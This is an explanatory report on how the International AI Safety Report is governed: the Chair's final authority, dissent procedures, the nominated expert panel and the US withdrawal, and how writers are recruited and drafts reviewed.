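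Countries that use AI but do not build the leading systems have a further reason to object. In his foreword, Vaishnaw wrote that for India and the Global South, AI safety is closely tied to inclusion and to whether institutions are ready. For such countries, the global divide in AI research may matter as much as frontier risks. The UN's work is a better answer to this objection. The Indian Express reports that the UN panel examined the divide in some detail and found that the United States had about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and everyone else 10%. A body appointed by the UN General Assembly is also well suited to a question that concerns every country.

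The objection that some of the missing risks belong at the frontier is harder to answer. The 2025 report warned that if hospitals and banks all rely on a few AI systems, one fault could disrupt many of them at once. More organisations are likely to depend on these systems as they become more capable, so this risk should grow with AI progress, much as the risk of cyberattacks does. The 2026 edition discusses failures that spread from one part of society to another, but only in its section on resilience. Market concentration has a stronger claim to its own section than copyright does.

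On balance, the narrower scope is defensible, and more so since the UN panel began publishing. Bengio's case would be stronger if he had explained why each of the six sections had to be removed.

### Did anyone revise the rules?

Paragraph 14 of the UK government's rules says that the principles and procedures "should be reviewed and updated ahead of publication of further reports", but it does not say who should review and update them. The interim report and the 2025 edition counted as a single first report, so the review was due before February 2026.

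No revised version of the February 2024 rules seems to be public. In October 2025, the UK government's page for the rules recorded only one change since their publication, a new list of panel members on 4 July 2025. Officials therefore edited the page while the second report was being prepared, but left the rules in place. A later revision could have appeared on the Report's own website, where the UK government now sends readers for updates and future reports.

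Someone may also have reviewed the rules privately and decided to keep them. Paragraph 14 does not explicitly require the result of a review to be published. But under paragraph 3 the process should be publicly known, and it would be odd to meet that principle with rules that outsiders could not read.

The missing revision matters more for the procedures than for the principles. Paragraph 15 limits everything after it, including the powers of the Chair and the role of the panel, to the two versions of the first report. On a literal reading, those procedures had expired by the time the 2026 edition came out, though the principles still applied.

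The closest thing to an update is the "About this Report" page in the 2026 edition, where Bengio and colleagues describe the Report's scope, independence and review process. They repeat that it makes no specific policy recommendations, but they do not repeat the commitment to be transparent about contributors' interests.

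## Who has the final say over what it says?

Yoshua Bengio, the Chair, has the final say. The UK government's 2024 rules make the Chair responsible for a report from beginning to end (paragraph 16) and give him the final decision on its scope, writing group and content, "including wording in the final version" (paragraph 17).

As Chair, Bengio can therefore settle disputes about wording, even over a single word, and nobody can overrule him. The rules provide for no vote or appeal, and there is no body above the Chair. The secretariat advises him but makes no decisions. The UK government has indirect power because it chose the Chair, but the rules include no procedure for replacing him.

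These powers also make open conflict less likely, because a Chair who picks the writers will not often need to correct them, and nobody has to argue over the wording of a subject he has left out.

The principles limit Bengio, at least formally. In his 2024 account of the project, he wrote that the interim report made no policy recommendations "as requested", so he evidently regarded the ban on them as an instruction rather than his own editorial choice.

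Bengio has not always decided alone. In his foreword to the interim report, which the UK government published in May 2024, he thanked the expert advisory panel for comments that helped shape the report's scope. In a note at the end, he defended the decision to cover only general-purpose AI, but hoped that the contributors would "jointly identify" what to improve in the next report, a choice the rules did not oblige him to share.

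The UK government adds on its page for the 2025 edition that the Chair and the panel agreed the rules. If so, the nominees accepted from the start that one person could overrule them all. They may have had little time to consider the rules, because the government published them on the day it announced the panel.

### What "full discretion" means

In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues wrote that under the Chair's leadership the writing team "jointly had full discretion" over the content. The interim report and the 2025 edition have almost the same sentence, with "collectively" in place of "jointly". Taken literally, this conflicts with paragraph 17, because if thirty people share full discretion, none of them has the last word.

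The two statements are consistent if "full discretion" means that no government or company could dictate the text, which is probably what it means. The 2026 sentence appears under the label "Independence", and Bengio wrote in his forewords to both earlier publications that it mattered to him that the UK government had agreed to "complete independence" for the scientists. Paragraph 17 covers disagreements among those scientists. On this reading, "under the leadership of the Chair" includes his right to decide.

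This is the most sensible interpretation, but someone reading only the 2026 edition could easily miss it. The edition's disclaimer repeats that the Chair has ultimate responsibility, but neither the disclaimer nor the "About this Report" page mentions that he has the final decision on wording. Since the 2024 procedures may no longer have applied, the 2026 edition should have stated this again.

Other descriptions are less precise. In the abstract on Bengio's website, Bengio and colleagues write that over 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition and that "these independent experts" had full discretion over it. That total includes the panel, but the edition states that the panel "provided technical feedback only", a phrase also used in the second key update of November 2025. The citation suggested in the UK government's published text of the 2025 edition adds to the confusion by naming the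 panel's members among the authors.

Bengio had been just as imprecise when the UK government announced the panel in February 2024. He said that the countries behind the Bletchley Declaration would "all have a hand in" writing the report, but the rules gave them no such role.

The government's page for the 2025 edition, by contrast, overstates the report's independence. It claims "no industry or government influence over the content", then says that the Chair and writers considered all the feedback and included it where needed. If comments from AI companies or government officials changed the text, they influenced it, so the accurate claim would have been "no control".

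### How an objection becomes a footnote

Paragraphs 31 to 33 of the rules set out what happens when panel members disagree. An invented example shows how the procedure would work.

Suppose a draft says "AI tools have made it easier for untrained people to carry out cyberattacks". A panel member from Country A objects that most of the evidence comes from companies that sell security products, and wants "may have made it easier". A member from Country B thinks the draft is already too cautious and wants "much easier".

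The secretariat collects their comments, and the panel discusses the sentence at one of its meetings, which Bengio chairs. He and the secretariat have to look for wording that both members can accept. "Security companies report that AI tools have made it easier" might work, because readers can see where the claim comes from.

If the members still disagree after the meeting, Bengio decides. He might keep the original sentence because an independent study supports it. The panel then receives a near-final version of the whole report, and the member from Country A, who still thinks the sentence is too strong, may have that view noted in a footnote or an appendix. The sentence stays, and readers of the published report can see both the finding and a named panel member's view that the evidence was too weak.

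The rules do not cover who drafts a note of dissent, how long it can be or whether the Chair may reply. They are also written for disagreements among panel members, not between the whole panel and the Chair. If all 33 nominees in January 2025 had told Bengio that a sentence was wrong, paragraph 17 would still have let him keep it. But 33 notes of dissent would have badly damaged the report, and that risk probably gives the panel more influence than its formal powers do.

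Only panel members have this option. The writers "assume shared credit" for the report under paragraph 20, but neither they nor the senior advisers have a right to a footnote if the Chair overrules them. This is a gap, because some of the people best able to judge a technical sentence have no formal way to disown it.

### One person has used the option

The interim report has a "Differing views" page just before the glossary. Both entries are from Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's nominee, who then worked at the research funder Science Foundation Ireland.

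In one, he objected that the general tone was "excessively negative". He accepted that the report described the future of AI as open, but feared that its language might make the outlook for humanity seem bleak whatever anyone did, and that policymakers would then take less notice of the report.

In the other entry, Seoighe asked for future editions to assess how generative AI affects education, democratic processes and the ways people get information. He wanted them to cover regulatory approaches as well as technical solutions, and to explain how human rights assessments could reduce risks before anyone develops or deploys a system. He considered the lack of material on these assessments a significant omission.

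In both entries, Seoighe objected to tone and coverage and did not dispute any finding. Experiments cannot settle such objections, so the Chair's judgement counts most on them. The entries are short third-person summaries, each headed with his name and country. It is unclear from them whether the Irish government shared his concerns, and Bengio printed no reply.

Seoighe was still on the panel for the 2025 edition, and some later changes were in line with his requests. The opening page of that edition states that in most applications AI helps people and organisations to be more effective, a sentence missing from the equivalent page of the interim report. The 2026 edition has a section on making society more resilient as well as one on technical safeguards. The Report moved away from what he wanted on human rights, which Bengio and colleagues now list among the broader concerns that other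 assessments cover. Other contributors may have wanted the same changes, so it is impossible to tell how much difference the dissent made.

Neither the 2025 nor the 2026 edition has a "Differing views" section or records any objections in its front matter. Dissent could still appear in footnotes, which the rules also allow.

An absence of dissent would not mean that everyone agreed, either. The 2025 edition states at the front that its contributors "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major". Panel members may have felt that the text already presented those disagreements fairly, in which case the process had worked well. Some may also have been reluctant to object by name in a publication that their own government supported. In 2026, they may also not have been offered the option, given the doubt over whether the old procedures still applied. One sentence in each edition,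 recording that panel members had the option and whether any used it, would remove the uncertainty.

A government can also stay off the list. The United States had a nominee for the interim report and the 2025 edition, but Bengio and colleagues do not list it among the countries in 2026. The contributor pages do not explain why, so readers learn less from the absence than from Seoighe's two short entries.

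### What the IPCC does differently

The IPCC helped to inspire the Report's rules, but the UK chose almost the opposite arrangement for approving the text. The IPCC's member governments approve its summary for policymakers line by line, so they can contest any sentence in it before publication. With the Report, a government that objects to a sentence must rely on its nominee to persuade the Chair.

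The clearest advantage of the Report's arrangement is speed. The interim report came out about fifteen weeks after the rules did. The 2025 edition came out less than eight weeks after writing ended, and in that time Bengio added his note on OpenAI's o3. The note also mentions R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in the same month as the report. Thirty governments probably could not have agreed on the wording of such a note before it was out of date.

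The scientists also keep control of the text, so they do not have to soften a finding in one paragraph to win a government's support for another. Bengio's final say offers some protection against the lobbying he had feared in 2023. But that protection depends heavily on one person, and a weak or partisan Chair would have the same powers.

The drawback of this arrangement is that governments commit themselves to very little. A government that has approved a sentence word by word will find it awkward to dismiss it later. No government has approved any sentence in the Report this way, and under the 2026 disclaimer the text need not represent the views of the governments that supported it. The Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report nevertheless announced the 2026 edition as "backed by" the panel. The panel did help, but readers could wrongly take the phrase to mean that the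 panel, or the governments behind it, approved the findings.

Some arrangements fall between these two. *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), a proposal for how the UN Scientific Panel should work, suggests an Advisory Council that could amend a report's text by a two-thirds majority. The council would also approve the final version, by consensus if possible and otherwise by two-thirds. The proposal defends this departure from IPCC practice by arguing that an AI panel would cover an unusually broad range of issues, and that the UN General Assembly already decides its most important questions by the same majority.

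The rule was meant to win political support without letting one country block a report. Under it, 22 of the 33 members of the International AI Safety Report's panel could have approved the text in January 2025, but the same 22 could also have rewritten a finding that the scientists believed to be correct. For a yearly review of fast-moving evidence, it is probably better to give the Chair the final decision, especially if panel members who disagree can say so in print. Governments that want a politically binding text can negotiate one separately.

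### Why the text need not be the Chair's opinion

According to the 2026 disclaimer, the Report "does not necessarily represent the views of the Chair" or of any individual writer or adviser. This looks odd because the Chair has the final decision on every word.

Bengio can approve a report containing opinions he rejects because his job is to decide whether the text describes the evidence fairly, and a fair description will include them. The 2025 edition, for example, had to report the view that loss of control was implausible, although he plainly did not share it.

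The disclaimer also helps the writers and senior advisers. They cannot record a dissent, but the disclaimer at least prevents readers from assuming that each of them believes every sentence.

The interim report and the 2025 edition had a stronger disclaimer, that the report "does not represent" the Chair's views. This was too strong. In his note on o3, Bengio wrote that many experts, "including myself", had until recently thought one of o3's test results out of reach. That was certainly his own view, and he presumably agreed with much of the rest of the report too. The 2026 edition corrected this by adding "necessarily". The same disclaimer still gives him ultimate responsibility for the report, so he has to answer for the fairness of a passage even when he disagrees with the opinion it describes.

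### Chair and researcher

Bengio sometimes makes clear in public which role he is speaking in. *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), an interview published by the AI news site Transformer on the day the 2026 edition came out, identifies two of his answers as given as a researcher rather than as Chair.

One was about international agreements. Bengio said it was in countries' "rational interest" to reach an agreement on AI, as they had on nuclear risks, and that he was becoming more optimistic about this as evidence of risk grew. The other was about alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. When asked whether researchers would solve it before AI transformed society, he replied, "I really don't know", and added that he was not confident enough to retire and leave the work to others. Both answers were rightly kept separate from the Report, since the first is a view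 on policy and the second a personal judgement.

The separation was less clear elsewhere in the interview. Bengio said that AI was advancing much faster than people's ability to manage its risks, and that this "puts the ball in the hands of the policymakers". His claim about the pace of AI is close to the Report's conclusion about risk management. The remark about policymakers is closer to a call for action, and Transformer put a version of it in the headline without marking it as his opinion as a researcher. Readers could reasonably have taken the headline for a message from the Report.

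But the Report does not simply reflect his opinions. In the same interview, he complained that the media and the public paid too little attention to how AI could entrench monopolies or help politicians hold on to power. Although he had the final say over the scope of the 2026 edition, it was the first without a section on market concentration.

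## Who sits on the expert advisory panel, and who chooses them?

Governments choose nearly all the members of the expert advisory panel. Each participating country nominates one person, and so do the EU, the OECD and the UN. Bengio has no say in who the members are, although he can overrule them.

In July 2025 the panel's members included the chief technology officer of Sony and a lawyer from the US Department of Commerce. When the 2026 edition came out seven months later, the United States no longer had anyone on the panel.

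### How a country gets a seat

Nations decide who sits on the panel by nominating its members, under paragraph 23 of the UK government's 2024 rules. The secretariat leads the process of forming the panel and works with those nations to do so (paragraph 28). In practice, this probably means asking each government for a name and following up on late replies. The rules don't give the secretariat or the Chair the power to reject a nominee.

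They don't set any qualifications for nominees either. When Bengio appoints writers and senior advisers, he has to follow the Report's principles, one of which calls for experts "across a breadth of views". Governments have no such duty when they nominate someone, and would find it hard to meet one, because each nominates only one person and doesn't control the others' choices. If twenty governments nominated people who thought the risks of AI exaggerated, the panel would be lopsided without anyone having broken a rule. When the UK government announced the panel, Michelle Donelan, then its technology secretary, said that it would "ensure a diverse range of opinions". Nobody can ensure that, although thirty governments choosing separately will probably produce some diversity.

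A government's ability to nominate a panel member depends on whether the UK invited its country to the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. No other country had joined the panel by February 2026. The panel includes three African countries (Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda) and two South American countries (Brazil and Chile).

This could have changed under paragraph 25, which calls for the membership to be re-evaluated after each AI Safety Summit. The rules don't make clear who should do this, or whether they should reconsider the countries or only the individuals. Two more summits, in Seoul and Paris, took place before the UK last updated its list of members, and the only new participant was the OECD.

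The individual members have changed more often. Of the 33 people named in the UK government's 2025 edition, 27 were still on the government's list that July. Kenya, the United Arab Emirates, the United States and the OECD had new members, and two countries had none. The UK had already replaced its first member, Angela McLean, the government's Chief Scientific Adviser, with Chris Johnson, the Chief Scientific Adviser at DSIT.

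The July update came five months after the Paris summit, so it may have been the re-evaluation that paragraph 25 requires. It may also just reflect people changing jobs. The UK government recorded only that it had updated the list.

### From 32 seats to 33 and back

| Date | Countries | International bodies | Total seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 30 | EU, UN | 32 |
| January 2025 | 30 | EU, OECD, UN | 33 |
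| July 2025 | 30, two of them without a nominee | EU, OECD, UN | 33 |
| February 2026 | 29 | EU, OECD, UN | 32 |

The OECD joined between May 2024 and January 2025. *Safety of advanced AI under the spotlight*, the UK government's announcement of the interim report, still described a panel from 30 nations, the EU and the UN. The panel for the 2025 edition included an OECD nominee, Jerry Sheehan, who ran the organisation's directorate for science, technology and innovation.

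The total in 2026 was therefore the same as in 2024, although one of the original members had gone. The usual description of the panel makes this harder to notice. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues refer to nominees from "over 30 countries and international organisations". This is true of the 29 countries and three organisations combined, but a hurried reader will take it to mean more than 30 countries. A year earlier, the UK government gave an exact combined total of 33. For 2026, Bengio and colleagues gave the exact count in the abstract on Bengio's website.

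### What the members do

The panel's formal duties are light. According to paragraph 24, it should meet at least twice during each report's development and give feedback on drafts.

Two meetings would give the panel little time to discuss a report of well over a hundred pages. If a meeting lasted two hours and all 33 members spoke, each would have less than four minutes. Most of the panel's feedback must therefore come in writing. Bengio and colleagues explain in the 2026 edition that the panel reviewed a consolidated draft, but they do not give the number of meetings or how many members sent comments. Readers therefore cannot tell whether some nominees went through every chapter while others did very little.

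At the start, in February 2024, the UK expected a more active panel whose members would engage "regularly" throughout the work and build a broad consensus on AI safety research.

The members' duty to promote the findings at home comes from the UK government's July 2025 list, not the 2024 rules. This duty is a little awkward for people who also criticise the drafts, because a member who had put an objection on record would still have to publicise the report that contained it. But the two duties are compatible, since a member can dislike the tone of a chapter and still want officials to read it.

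The duty to promote the report could be useful, because many ministries will not see a 150-page report in English unless someone brings it to their attention. Australia's industry department, for example, has a web page that introduces the second key update and names Australia's panel member and the Australian organisations that contributed. There appears to be no public account of what panel members from other countries have done.

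### The people governments send

The UK's list of 4 July 2025 is the most detailed one with job titles. It has 31 names, which fall roughly into these groups:

| Type of post | Number | Who nominated them |
|---|---|---|
| Officials and advisers in ministries and public agencies | 12 | France, Ireland, Israel, Italy, Kenya, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, Switzerland, Türkiye, United Arab Emirates, United States |
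| Government science advisers | 3 | Canada, New Zealand, United Kingdom |
| Members of expert bodies that advise on policy | 2 | Netherlands, Ukraine |
| Academics | 5 | Brazil, Chile, China, India, South Korea |
| Heads of research or innovation centres | 4 | Germany, Indonesia, Rwanda, Spain |
| Company executives | 2 | Japan, Mexico |
| Officials of international bodies | 3 | EU, OECD, UN |

Some of these placements are debatable. Ireland's Ciarán Seoighe works for a public research funder, for instance, and is hardly a typical civil servant.

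South Korea's entry needed a correction. The list gives Lee Kyoung Mu's job as "Technical Adviser to the Honourable Minister of Communications, Innovation and Digital Economy", which is the exact title of Nigeria's nominee, Olubunmi Ajala, so someone probably copied the wrong line. The 2025 edition lists Lee in the department of electrical and computer engineering at Seoul National University, and he is classed as an academic in the table.

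Fifteen of the 28 people countries had nominated were officials or government science advisers and only five were academics, a very different mix from the writing team's. The officials' roles also vary a good deal. France's Guillaume Avrin coordinates his country's AI policy, and Türkiye's Ahmet Halit Hatip is responsible for EU and foreign relations at the industry ministry.

A panel of both computer scientists and officials suits a report for policymakers, because the scientists are more likely to catch a misread study and the officials a paragraph that a minister would not understand. Mona Nemer, Canada's nominee, should be able to catch both, since explaining science to a government is her job.

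China's nominee since February 2024 has been Yi Zeng, a professor at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Brazil, Chile and India also nominated academics. Nominating an academic may suit governments that want to influence the science without seeming to commit themselves, because people are less likely to mistake a professor's comment for official policy.

Japan chose Hiroaki Kitano, the chief technology officer of Sony. Because he held a country's seat, Kitano had the right to see the near-final text and to have a dissent printed. The 2024 rules give neither right to other companies, which take part as outside reviewers in a separate group. Mexico's nominee, José Ramón López Portillo, is the managing director of LobsterTel. The rules do not address the possibility that a company's interests and a country's might differ, though there may be good reasons for both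 choices, and two executives among 31 members could not dominate the panel.

It is also unclear for whom members speak. The rules call them "nominated representatives", which suggests that they speak for their governments, but also describe the panel as an advisory body. The rules neither require nor forbid members to follow government instructions. Presumably a government lawyer would check her comments with colleagues before sending them, while a professor would not.

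The 2026 edition still counts all the nominees among its "independent experts". That description fits the professor well enough, but a serving official is not independent of the government that employs them, though they may be independent of the writing team and of AI companies.

Australia and the Philippines were the two countries without a nominee in July 2025, both marked "Awaiting nomination". Australia's previous member was Bronwyn Fox of the University of New South Wales. By the second key update in November, its member was Liming Zhu, a research director at Data61, part of the national science agency CSIRO. The 2026 edition lists the Philippines among the nominating countries, so it presumably nominated someone too.

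The UK said in July that the panel had representatives from 30 nations, although two of them had sent nobody. The figure evidently included empty seats, which matters for working out when the United States left.

### The United States leaves the list

The first American member was Saif M. Khan. He advised the US commerce secretary on critical and emerging technologies, according to the Jersey Evening Post's *International expert panel for AI Safety report unveiled*. He was still the US member in the 2025 edition, which came out nine days after Donald Trump returned to the presidency.

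By July 2025 Abby Warren, a deputy general counsel at the Department of Commerce responsible for AI and technology, had replaced him. The United States therefore still took part, at least formally, after the change of president. The switch to a lawyer is only weak evidence that the department had begun to worry about what it was putting its name to.

The two key updates help to date the United States' departure from the panel. The UK government published them on 15 October and 25 November 2025, and both note that the panel had representatives from 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD. The 2026 edition, published on 3 February, lists 29 countries, and the United States is not among them. The published membership therefore changed in the ten weeks between the second update and the 2026 edition.

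Bengio's account suggests that the real break came late. When the 2026 edition was published, he told a journalist that the United States had given feedback on earlier versions and then declined to sign the final one. The break could still have come earlier, because the UK had already shown that it would count a country with no nominee.

The word "sign" is puzzling because the 2024 rules do not ask anyone to sign anything. Perhaps the secretariat asked governments before publication whether they agreed to be listed as contributors, and the United States said no. This would explain why the edition omits the country instead of recording a vacancy, as the UK had done for Australia and the Philippines. It seems less likely that governments had to endorse the text in some way, which would mean the project had added a step that nobody has published and that would be hard to reconcile with a purely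 advisory panel.

The US government has not publicly explained the decision. The Department of Commerce did not respond when the journalist asked about it, so it is unclear whether officials objected to something in the text or simply did not want their country's name on an international report.

The wider politics point towards the second reason. At a UN Security Council debate in September 2025, the United States strongly opposed every multilateral initiative on AI governance, according to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. Axios (2025) reported that no American official spoke at AI Safety Connect, an event held alongside the UN General Assembly that month. The speakers included policymakers from Finland, Singapore and India, and people from the AI safety institutes of Canada and China. Nicolas Miailhe, one of the event's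 founders, told Axios he wanted the US government to be "more publicly supportive".

This is suggestive but not conclusive, because the Report recommends no policies and binds nobody, so a government could oppose global rules on AI and still help check the science. American officials may have done both. Planning for the 2026 edition lasted until July 2025, so they probably commented on its drafts around the time their government was attacking global AI governance at the UN.

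### What the absence changes

The US absence did not affect Bengio's authority to publish, since the panel only advises him and the 2024 rules set no quorum for it. A country that nominates nobody gives up its place at the meetings, its access to drafts and its option to record a dissent. If the United States did comment on earlier versions, it had already used most of its influence on the 2026 text and gave up mainly the option to dissent.

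American researchers stayed involved after their government left, so the science in the 2026 edition probably suffered little. Nine of the 33 people who wrote the edition worked at American universities, as did seven of the 24 senior advisers. Microsoft, IBM and other American companies still reviewed the draft.

Losing the American seat hurt the Report more as a way of informing governments, and it matters more than losing almost any other seat would. No American official now has the duty to promote the findings in Washington, although more of the leading AI developers are in the United States than anywhere else and any national law on those companies would have to come from there. The US government may also know things about their systems that other governments do not, and a nominee could at least have warned the writers when a public source was misleading.

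The absence does mean the US government cannot press for softer wording, but the gain is small because Bengio could refuse such requests anyway.

The United States could return to the panel quite easily. If paragraph 23 still applies, it would only need to nominate someone, and would not have to apply for readmission or explain why it left.

### What "technical feedback only" means

The 2026 edition states that the panel "provided technical feedback only." The 2025 edition has no such statement on its list of members. The wording first appeared in the key update of October 2025, when the project still counted the United States among its 30 countries.

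If a chapter describes how licensing AI developers might work, nobody can cite the panel as evidence that Japan or Kenya supports licensing.

The reason for adding the statement is less obvious. It may have been meant to reassure governments nervous about being associated with the findings, though if so, it did not reassure the United States enough.

The word "only" also seems to narrow the panel's job. Under the 2024 rules, members advise the Chair on "the content of the Report", which covers much more than technical accuracy. Seoighe's objections to the tone and coverage of the interim report were legitimate comments on content, but hardly technical ones. If the new wording is meant strictly, a member with similar concerns in 2026 might have thought they fell outside the panel's role.

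It probably isn't meant so strictly, because elsewhere in the 2026 edition Bengio and colleagues give the panel a larger role. They write that over 100 experts, including the panel, "guided" the Report's development, and in his foreword Bengio thanks the nominees for their "guidance". Guiding a report involves more than correcting its technical errors. The people running the project seem to want the panel to sound influential when they discuss international cooperation, but modest when they discuss who is responsible for the text.

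### Do 30 countries back the Report?

Official announcements have encouraged people to think that the countries on the panel endorse the report. In May 2024 the UK government introduced the interim report as research "supported by over 30 nations", as well as the EU and the UN. The panel had exactly 30 nations at the time, and their role had been to nominate people to comment on the report. The 2026 announcement from the Office of the Chair said only that the report was "backed by" the panel, but readers can easily take this to mean that 30 countries backed it.

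Only 29 countries took part in 2026, so that version has the wrong number. It also equates nominating an expert with endorsing a report, but governments chose their nominees before there were any findings to endorse. They had named them by 1 February 2024, and the interim report did not come out until mid-May. Most of the members on the July 2025 list had already served on the previous edition, so their governments had chosen them before anyone began to write the next one.

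Some governments have done more than nominate panel members. Ministers from the UK and France, which was about to host the next summit, wrote a joint foreword to the 2025 edition, saying they were "pleased to present" it. In 2026, ministers from the UK and India, the next summit's host, each wrote a foreword. These forewords reasonably count as public support for the Report from those governments, though they don't commit the ministers to every finding. No other government on the 2026 panel did anything comparable in the Report.

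Twenty-nine governments and three international bodies nominated experts who could comment on the drafts. The group of governments is unusual because it includes China, India, Israel, Saudi Arabia and Ukraine.

The American decision shows that a government can have its name left off an edition, which makes the remaining names slightly more informative. Twenty-nine governments, including China's, kept theirs on it. This could be a sign of approval, or it may only mean that they saw no reason to object.

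## How are the authors chosen and the drafts reviewed?

Governments choose the panel, and Bengio chooses the writers and senior advisers. Under the UK government's 2024 rules, he must look for writers "from a range of backgrounds and areas of expertise", and the names of everyone he appoints have to be public. The rules do not cover how to find candidates, what to pay them or what to do if one of them has a financial interest in AI.

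### The only public call for writers

Mila's *Call for applications* (2024), which sought writers for the interim report, seems to be the only public recruitment notice. The institute posted it on 16 February 2024, two weeks after the UK government issued the rules.

Mila wanted each writer to draft one or more sections of one to ten pages, review the literature in a balanced way and ask experts for feedback. The writer would then revise the text in response to comments from the panel and others, and check it again after "central writers" had edited it. Mila expected this to take one or two weeks of full-time work in March. That is little time to review the research on a subject such as cyberattacks, so the job suited people who already knew their subject.

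Applicants had to meet these conditions:

- They had nearly finished a PhD or had equivalent experience.
- They could write clearly for policymakers.
- They had significant expertise in AI misuse, systemic risks, testing what frontier AI can do, or risk management.
- They had links to a leading academic programme or a civil society organisation working on AI.
- They did not work for a commercial company.

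Mila encouraged applications from citizens of countries with little presence in AI policy discussions. It offered co-author credit and payment, but did not state the amount in the notice.

Doctoral students do much of the research on AI, which may justify requiring only a near-finished PhD for a report to governments. Tiancheng Hu, a doctoral student, helped write the 2026 report's section on current capabilities, according to the University of Cambridge.

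The ban on company employees excludes some of the people who know most about the newest systems, because they work for the companies that build them. It is still a sensible rule for a report that assesses those companies' products. But it covers only employment, and the notice contained no request for applicants to declare shares in AI companies or paid advisory work for them.

Bengio seems to have kept to the rule since then, because no writer of any edition lists a major AI company as an employer. It is unclear whether the rule formally applied after 2024, as no call for the 2025 or 2026 edition appears to be public. The IPCC recruits more openly. Its *Call for nominations* for the current assessment, with nominations due in April 2025, covered both authors and the editors who oversee the review.

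For the 2026 edition, the UK government hired Mila to "identify, source and recruit" the experts, according to *International Resource* (2025), a contract notice from the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology (DSIT). DSIT awarded the £720,000 contract without a competition. The notice does not show how much of the money was for the writers.

Mila was an obvious choice to look for candidates, given its contacts and its experience with the first two publications. But Bengio, who chooses from those candidates, founded Mila and still advises it. There is no obvious sign that Mila has favoured its own staff. Two of the 17 writers who worked on the interim report were Mila staff, as were two of the 30 in 2025 and one of the 33 in 2026.

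Much else about the appointments is not public, including how many people applied in 2024 and how many of the writers Bengio approached himself. There seems to have been no public call for the senior advisers, and neither the rules nor the contributor pages mention whether they receive a fee.

### Three writing teams

For the interim report and the 2025 edition, Sören Mindermann of Mila was the scientific lead and Daniel Privitera of the KIRA Center, a think tank, was the lead writer. For the 2026 edition, Bengio replaced these two posts with nine posts for lead writers, chapter leads and core writers. Mindermann and Privitera stayed on as consultants after the planning phase.

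The 2026 edition does not define "core writer". Presumably the nine people in the more senior posts did much of the drafting and made the sections fit together, while members of the writing group worked on their own subjects.

Every writer of the interim report stayed for the 2025 edition, but only 13 of that edition's 30 writers returned in 2026. Of the nine people in senior posts that year, only Philip Fox had been on the previous team. Most of the continuity came from the senior advisers, since 23 of the 24 in 2026 had also advised on the 2025 edition.

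The narrower scope probably explains some of the departures. Tobin South led the 2025 edition's sections on privacy and Shayne Longpre led the one on copyright, according to the MIT Media Lab, where both did research. The 2026 edition has no section on either subject, and neither man helped write it, although South commented on it as an outside reviewer.

The contributor pages give each writer's employer. They fall roughly into these groups:

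| Employer | Interim report | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universities | 8 | 17 | 14 |
| Scientific research institutes, such as Mila and the Alan Turing Institute | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Think tanks, non-profits and similar organisations | 6 | 9 | 12 |
| Public funding agency | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| None ("independent") | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 17 | 30 | 33 |

University staff made up most of the writers in 2025 but not in 2026. Several of the think tanks and non-profits represented on the 2026 team, including Apollo Research, SaferAI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, work mainly on the risks of advanced AI. Their focus suits an edition about emerging risks, but it may also bias the team, because people who work on AI risk for a living probably worry about it more than the average computer scientist does.

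Bengio has appointed some people who disagree with him. Sayash Kapoor, one of the writers, and Arvind Narayanan, a senior adviser, are well known for doubting predictions that AI will soon transform society. Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, also senior advisers, have warned that AI could threaten humanity. But it is hard to say how balanced the team is as a whole, because nobody seems to have surveyed its members' views.

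The team is less international than the panel. Kwan Yee Ng works for Beijing-based Concordia AI, but nearly all the other 2026 writers with a named employer work for organisations in Europe or North America. An employer's location is weak evidence of where someone grew up, and the senior advisers include professors in Brazil, Chile and China. Still, the 2024 call encouraged applications from countries with less of a voice, and there is little sign in the list of employers that this worked.

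### What "over 100 experts" includes

The number of experts in the announcements is much larger than the number of writers. These are the people on each contributor list, apart from the secretariat and outside reviewers:

| Role | Interim report | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Writing team | 17 | 30 | 33 |
| Senior advisers | 26 | 32 | 24 |
| Panel | 32 | 33 | 32 |
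| Advisers to the Chair | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 76 | 96 | 92 |
| Number of experts stated in the publication | 75 | 96 | Over 100 |

The UK government's 2025 edition gives the exact total as 96, including Bengio. The interim report gives 75, one fewer than the number of names on the list, probably because that figure excludes Bengio.

The 2026 figure is harder to explain. Bengio and colleagues write that over 100 experts "guided" and "contributed" to the edition, but the roles add up to only 92, and they never explain whom they counted. Adding the 14 members of the secretariat would give 106, but their job is to organise the work. Adding instead the 71 "informal reviewers" whom Bengio and colleagues thank by name would give 163, so the claim would be true if the reviewers count.

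The Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report wrongly announced the 2026 edition as "authored by" over 100 independent experts. Only 34 people, including Bengio, wrote it. The announcement also mentions the panel separately, as though its members were additional to the hundred. Without them, the list of contributors has only 60 names, 24 of whom are senior advisers.

Mila's *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025) makes a more serious mistake by describing all 96 experts as "nominated by 30 countries, the UN, EU, and OECD". Those governments and organisations nominated only the 33 panel members. Mila's description implies that governments picked the writers, which the rules were designed to prevent.

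Author lists can also make it look as if more people wrote a document than did. The list for the UK government's second key update includes Daron Acemoglu, a senior adviser, as well as the people who drafted it, because advisers share credit as contributors.

Thirty-four people were responsible for writing the 2026 edition, and well over a hundred others had the chance to comment on it.

### How a draft is reviewed

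The 2024 rules provide for comments from the panel and advice from the senior advisers, but do not mention reviewers from companies or civil society. That part of the process seems to have developed through practice.

For the interim report, the UK government thanked only five organisations, all based in the UK, and three individuals for comments. One of the five was the AI Safety Institute, which also hosted the secretariat, and none was an AI company. Bengio acknowledged in his foreword that the report had no doubt missed some perspectives and evidence, and called feedback "precious". The 2025 edition named 33 outside organisations, and the 2026 edition named 48, of which 30 were civil society groups and 18 were companies.

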